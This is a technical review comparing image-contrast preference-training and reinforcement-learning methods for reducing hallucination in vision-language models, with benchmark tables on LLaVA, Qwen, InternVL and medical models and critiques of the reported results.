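Much of the evidence for image-based preference training comes from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, and from tests that count invented objects. The model is still common in this research. For example, *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) compares methods on the model's 7B and 13B versions. Tests on newer models cover more skills and have more mixed results.

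### Six methods on two newer models

Deng and colleagues trained two 7B models from 2024, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave and LLaVA-OneVision, with DPO, mDPO, V-DPO, S-VCO, SymMPO and their own IC-VCO. V-DPO contrasts images and uses classifier-free guidance, a technique that amplifies the effect of the image on the model's predictions. Each method trained once on pairs with synthetic images and once on edited pairs. The overall score gives equal weight to five benchmarks:

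- HallusionBench tests resistance to visual illusions and to assumptions that come from language alone.
- AMBER, through its yes-or-no questions, tests objects, attributes and relations.
- CRPE tests the recognition of objects and their relations.
- R-Bench tests robustness to corrupted images.
- BLINK covers 14 visual tasks.

| Training | NeXT-Interleave, synthetic | NeXT-Interleave, edited | OneVision, synthetic | OneVision, edited |
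|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.14 | 59.14 | 62.46 | 62.46 |
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| V-DPO | 60.15 | 60.38 | 65.08 | 66.31 |
| S-VCO | 60.81 | 61.41 | 66.00 | 66.34 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

IC-VCO has the highest score in every column, but its advantage over plain DPO depends heavily on the base model. On OneVision with edited pairs, DPO improves the score by 3.62 points and IC-VCO by 4.36, so most of the gain comes from comparing answers. On NeXT-Interleave, DPO gains only 1.26 points, compared with 4.21 for IC-VCO. The image comparisons seem to matter more there, but much of the difference comes from the margin losses, since removing them cuts IC-VCO's lead over DPO by about three quarters.

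V-DPO stays within 0.25 points of DPO in all four columns. S-VCO does worse than mDPO on NeXT-Interleave, although it clearly beat mDPO on the same model in its own paper. The two papers use different training data and benchmarks, so neither ranking is likely to hold in every setting.

HallusionBench accounts for nearly two thirds of DPO's improvement on OneVision with edited pairs. One of the benchmark's measures gives credit only if the model answers a question correctly for each version of an image, which directly tests whether the model's answers follow the image. On this measure, OneVision's score rose from 24.95 to 37.88 with DPO and to 35.98 with IC-VCO. On NeXT-Interleave, IC-VCO scored higher, at 33.07 compared with 30.11 for DPO. A loss that compares only answers, such as DPO's, can therefore also make a model more responsive to changes in an image.

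### Relations and corrupted images

With edited pairs, IC-VCO lowered AMBER's relation score from 74.51 to 70.47 on NeXT-Interleave and from 75.98 to 73.96 on OneVision. With synthetic pairs, the score rose to 75.56 on NeXT-Interleave but fell to 73.20 on OneVision. The shortage of relation edits probably isn't the main reason, because DPO trained on the same edited pairs raised the score to 76.20 and 80.99, respectively.

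The margin loss may be a better explanation. In all four columns, the three methods that use one (mDPO, SymMPO and IC-VCO) have lower relation scores and higher object-existence scores than the other three. When Deng and colleagues removed the margin losses from IC-VCO on NeXT-Interleave, the relation score rose from 70.47 to 73.56 and the existence score fell from 92.73 to 90.90. A change in the model's bias toward answering "yes" could produce this pattern without any change in its visual perception.

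Before training, OneVision scored 66.16 on R-Bench's distorted images and 71.96 on the clean originals. Eleven of its twelve training runs lowered both scores, and only IC-VCO with edited pairs raised them slightly, to 66.68 and 72.08. DPO with edited pairs lowered them to 64.05 and 68.43. Because scores fell on clean images too, this looks like a general loss of accuracy on these questions rather than a loss of robustness. Scores on this benchmark move in steps of about 0.2 points, which implies roughly 500 questions, so one drop of two or three points would mean little. The repeated drops are stronger evidence, although all the runs share one starting model and one set of questions. On NeXT-Interleave, every run raised both scores.

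### The gain from edited pairs

Replacing synthetic pairs with edited ones helped every method on both models. The improvement ranged from 0.08 points for DPO to 0.61 for SymMPO on NeXT-Interleave, and from 0.25 for SymMPO to 1.23 for V-DPO on OneVision. IC-VCO gained 0.52 points on NeXT-Interleave and 0.56 on OneVision. These gains are small, but the edited data set was also slightly smaller, with about 19,000 examples instead of 21,000.

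Some of the gain may come from the edited set's answers, which are more closely matched than the old ones and differ by only a few words. DPO gained 1.11 points on OneVision even though its loss compares answers, not images. Training on the edited images with the old answers, where those still fit, would help separate the effect of the images from that of the answers.

### Gains and dependence on the image

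If image-based training works as intended, it should help most on questions that a model can't answer without the picture. To test this, *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* measures each benchmark's dependence on images as the percentage by which the untrained LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave's score drops without them. A fall from 50 to 25, for example, would count as 50% dependence. The paper then compares this number with each method's percentage improvement.

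S-VCO's gains grew with image dependence, more steeply than those of DPO or mDPO. ScienceQA, where images raise the base model's score by only about 4%, was the one benchmark on which this model got slightly worse. These are the main scores, with DPO and S-VCO both trained on the minimal contrasts in MVC:

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5, base | LLaVA-1.5, S-VCO | NeXT-Interleave, base | NeXT-Interleave, DPO | NeXT-Interleave, S-VCO |
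|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench score | 2.16 | 2.75 | 2.74 | 2.92 | 3.28 |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (%) | 57 | 46 | 46 | 38 | 35 |
| LLaVA-Bench (open-ended questions) | 61.2 | 69.5 | 74.5 | 83.5 | 85.0 |
| MM-Vet (combined skills) | 30.5 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 41.5 | 44.0 |
| CV-Bench (visual perception) | 59.3 | 63.5 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 71.0 |
| MMVP (visually similar image pairs) | 56.0 | 56.0 | 69.0 | 71.3 | 73.0 |
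| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 35.3 | 43.0 | 57.5 | 57.9 | 58.2 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 46.4 | 49.2 | 58.6 | 59.8 | 60.3 |
| ScienceQA | 66.8 | 67.2 | 74.8 | 73.8 | 73.9 |

The trend fits the method's purpose, but the test formats could produce some of it. The three most image-dependent benchmarks, LLaVA-Bench, MM-Vet and MMHal-Bench, require open-ended answers. On a multiple-choice test, a model without the image can still guess, which makes the test look less dependent on images. The average improvement also counts MMHal-Bench twice, once for its score and once for its hallucination rate. These two measures, which come from the same 96 questions, account for more than half of S-VCO's average gain on NeXT-Interleave.

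Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Staying VIGILant*, looked for the same trend within a single benchmark, which avoids the differences in format. They sorted POPE's object questions into three groups by how much removing the image changed the model's predictions. Their method, VIGIL, beat DPO by 0.7 points on the questions that depended least on the image, 4.7 on the middle group and 9.3 on those that depended most.

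However, these figures don't fit the paper's overall scores. Any group sizes that give VIGIL its overall score of 88.5 would give DPO roughly 83 to 84, but the paper reports 86.2 for DPO on that part of POPE. DPO's group figures may come from a harder part of the benchmark, which would exaggerate the trend.

The earlier evidence on how MFPO affects general ability comes from LLaVA-Bench. Jiang and colleagues report that MFPO raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 53.3 to 65.8 for conversation and from 53.4 to 60.0 for detailed description. A model trained on the RLHF-V corrections scored 55.8 and 56.1. MFPO therefore doesn't seem to reduce hallucination by making answers evasive or unhelpful, but neither category tests skills such as mathematics.

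LLaVA-Bench results also vary between papers. In the MFPO comparison, training on VLFeedback lowered LLaVA-1.5's conversation score to 51.3 and its description score to 49.3. In the S-VCO experiments, DPO on a sample of VLFeedback raised the model's LLaVA-Bench score from 61.2 to 68.1.

### Qwen and InternVL models

VIGIL provides tests on larger and more recent models. It applies the image reward loss without altering the picture. The model processes each chosen answer twice, and in the second pass the text tokens cannot attend to the image tokens. Write $m$ for the normal image and $\bar m$ for this blind condition, which takes the place of the altered image. VIGIL multiplies the loss by a factor

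$$\alpha=1-\tanh\big(|G|\big),\qquad G=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,t)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid \bar m,t)$$

and adds it to DPO. The dispreferred answers come from the reference model, which receives a prompt to include plausible details that are not in the image.

The factor reduces the weight of answers that already depend on the image. $\alpha$ is 0.54 when $G$ is 0.5, but only 0.005 when $G$ is 3. A gap of 3 is small when log-probabilities are summed over a long answer, so the image term may have little effect on most detailed descriptions. Because of the absolute value, an answer that the image makes much less likely also gets the same tiny weight as one that the image makes much more likely, although the first case most needs correction.

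On the hardest part of POPE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 82.8 after DPO and 86.9 after VIGIL. The 72B version scored 84.5 and 89.8. InternVL2.5-26B's hallucination rate on AMBER was 29.8% after DPO and 22.3% after VIGIL. These gains are sizeable for a very crude contrast, which hides the whole image rather than corrupting one key region. Without the image-based loss, the 7B model lost 3.2 points on an easier part of POPE. VIGIL also made the model better at finding the object that a phrase describes, with 49.5% accuracy on RefCOCOg compared with 44.8% after DPO.

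Errors in the paper make its numbers less reliable. LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B have identical POPE scores before preference training (80.5) and after DPO (82.8), DA-DPO (84.2) and VIGIL (86.9), which is very unlikely for different models. Another column lists MMHal-Bench hallucination rates of 2.15 to 2.78, but these look like scores on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 6, where higher is better. If so, VIGIL's lower numbers mean worse answers.

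Other methods in this family, including P²-DPO and HII-DPO, have also been tested on Qwen2.5-VL. The InternVL3 experiments with ACPO used only text pairs, so they provide little evidence about contrasting images. None of these studies tests a 2026 frontier model. This kind of training requires access to a model's weights, so outside researchers cannot apply it to most commercial systems.

### Reinforcement learning with masked images

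Newer models often learn to reason by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, add an image contrast to this training. They first examined 200 errors by a Qwen2.5-VL-3B model trained in the usual way and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image, such as assigning a label to the wrong side of a triangle.

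The usual method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each question. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433=1.73$ and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. A lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer based on a correct reading of the image.

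Perception-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO) hides part of the image, typically 60% of its patches, and recalculates the probability of the same answer. For an answer $o$, an image $m$ and its masked copy $m_{\text{mask}}$, it adds to the training objective

$$\gamma\,(\rho-\log\rho-1),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(o\mid m,t)}{\pi_\theta(o\mid m_{\text{mask}},t)}$$

This expression estimates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the two images. The weight $\gamma$ is about 0.01 or 0.02. The part in brackets is 0 if masking makes no difference, 0.31 if the answer is twice as likely with the full image, and 6.7 if it is ten times as likely. Like the image reward loss, the expression holds the text fixed and varies the image. But it needs no preference pairs, and it measures the ratio of the answer's probabilities with the two images, not how much that ratio has changed since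 the start of training.

The term doesn't always push in the intended direction. It is also positive, at 0.19, when the full image makes an answer half as likely, so training can increase it by making the answer even less likely. It applies to wrong answers as well as correct ones, and it has no upper limit. With $\gamma=0.04$, the 3B model collapsed and its average accuracy fell from 47.9% to 34.4%. A 7B model collapsed at $\gamma=0.02$ and began to write unrelated words in its reasoning. Penalizing the entropy (randomness) of the model's output with each image prevented the collapse of the 7B model, but not of the 3B model at $\gamma=0.04$.

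The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on mathematics, logic, counting and other reasoning tests. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Base model | Reinforcement learning | Without PAPO | With PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DAPO | 52.4 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | GRPO | 46.8 | 49.3 |

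The largest relative improvement, 17.5%, is misleading because the 7B model collapsed during DAPO training without PAPO. The GRPO result for the 7B model is a fairer comparison, but about three fifths of that gain comes from a single counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The most convincing result is from Qwen3-VL-2B, which improved on all nine measures. A second manual check found 30.5% fewer perception errors after PAPO than after GRPO.

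Random masks worked better than masks over the most prominent objects. This doesn't necessarily contradict MFPO, where noise in key regions worked best, because PAPO selects prominent objects without using the question or the answer. Its masks may therefore cover objects that don't matter and leave the decisive label visible. Hiding the entire image helped least, raising the 3B model's average only to 48.5%. The researchers also rejected pixel noise because it left too much of the content recognizable, and MFPO's altered images may have the same weakness.

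### Medical images

In a medical image, the key region may be a small lesion, and a single word such as "left" can decide whether a report is correct. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) combines local changes to the image with local changes to the answer. Its method, FIRE-MPO, starts from the model's own answer and changes only the clinically decisive words to make a correct and an incorrect version. The preference loss counts only the words that differ. A segmentation model finds the relevant image region, and FIRE-MPO adds noise there. A KL penalty on every token keeps the trained model close to the reference model.

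FIRE-MPO trains the model to prefer the correct answer when given the original X-ray and the incorrect answer when given the corrupted one. Each comparison holds the image fixed, so the partition functions cancel.

The researchers tested HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, on two sets of questions about scans (SLAKE and VQA-RAD) and on chest X-ray reports (IU-Xray). Higher scores are better:

| Image comparison added to the text pairs | SLAKE | VQA-RAD | IU-Xray | Average |
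|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 58.8 | 81.8 | 69.3 |
| Image reward loss | 63.1 | 58.1 | 77.7 | 66.3 |
| Reversed preference, noise on the lesion | 68.1 | 60.3 | 80.7 | 69.7 |
| Reversed preference, noise on the whole image | 66.4 | 59.7 | 79.1 | 68.4 |
| Reversed preference, cropped image | 56.1 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 61.7 |
| Reversed preference, black image | 66.7 | 55.3 | 60.2 | 60.7 |

Adding noise to the lesion worked better than every cruder alteration, which supports targeting key regions. But it improved the average by only 0.4 points over text pairs alone and slightly lowered the score for X-ray reports. Most of FIRE-MPO's advantage comes from the text pairs. It averaged 69.7, compared with 64.5 for DPO and 61.2 for the untrained model. On Qwen3-VL-4B, the averages were 67.4 for FIRE-MPO, 62.7 for DPO and 63.2 without preference training.

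The ordinary image reward loss lowered the average by three points. However, mDPO, which combines this loss with a margin loss, did slightly better than DPO on both models (64.8 and 63.9), so the loss doesn't always harm medical models. The held-out test examples came from the same data sets as the training examples, so the results don't show how the models would perform in another hospital.

The reversed preference also risks teaching the model to replace one unsupported claim with another. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues say that it makes the model refrain from a definitive answer when the evidence is corrupted, but the incorrect answer can be just as definitive as the correct one. For example, if noise hides an opacity in the left lung, the model may learn to prefer "right lung" to "left lung" when the image supports neither. A better preferred answer would be that the relevant area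 is unreadable.

### Untested aspects of trustworthiness

The image reward loss has a similar gap. It makes the chosen answer less likely when the evidence is missing, but doesn't specify what the model should answer instead. With the carrots blurred, the lost probability could go to "I can't tell what the vegetables are" or to "potatoes". The hallucination benchmarks mostly use images where the evidence is visible, so they don't show which happens. A direct test would be to ask the same questions about intact and obscured images and count how often the model answers that it can't tell. The test should also count refusals on the intact images, because a model that refuses every question would otherwise get a perfect score.

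The tests also don't measure calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them should be correct. Preference training could make calibration worse because its losses keep rewarding wider gaps between probabilities, even on pairs the model already ranks correctly. A model that is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right can also be much more useful than one with the same hallucination rate that is equally confident in both cases.

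Misleading prompts receive a little more attention. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) studies the hallucinations they can cause. MMHal-Bench has twelve questions with a false premise, and HallusionBench tests whether assumptions from language override the image. But a user may also insist on a false claim after the model has answered correctly, or include a wrong caption with the photograph. To test this, researchers could ask about the broccoli plate, tell the model that there is a fork on it, and see whether its answer changes. They would also need cases in which the user is right, since a trustworthy model should accept a valid correction.
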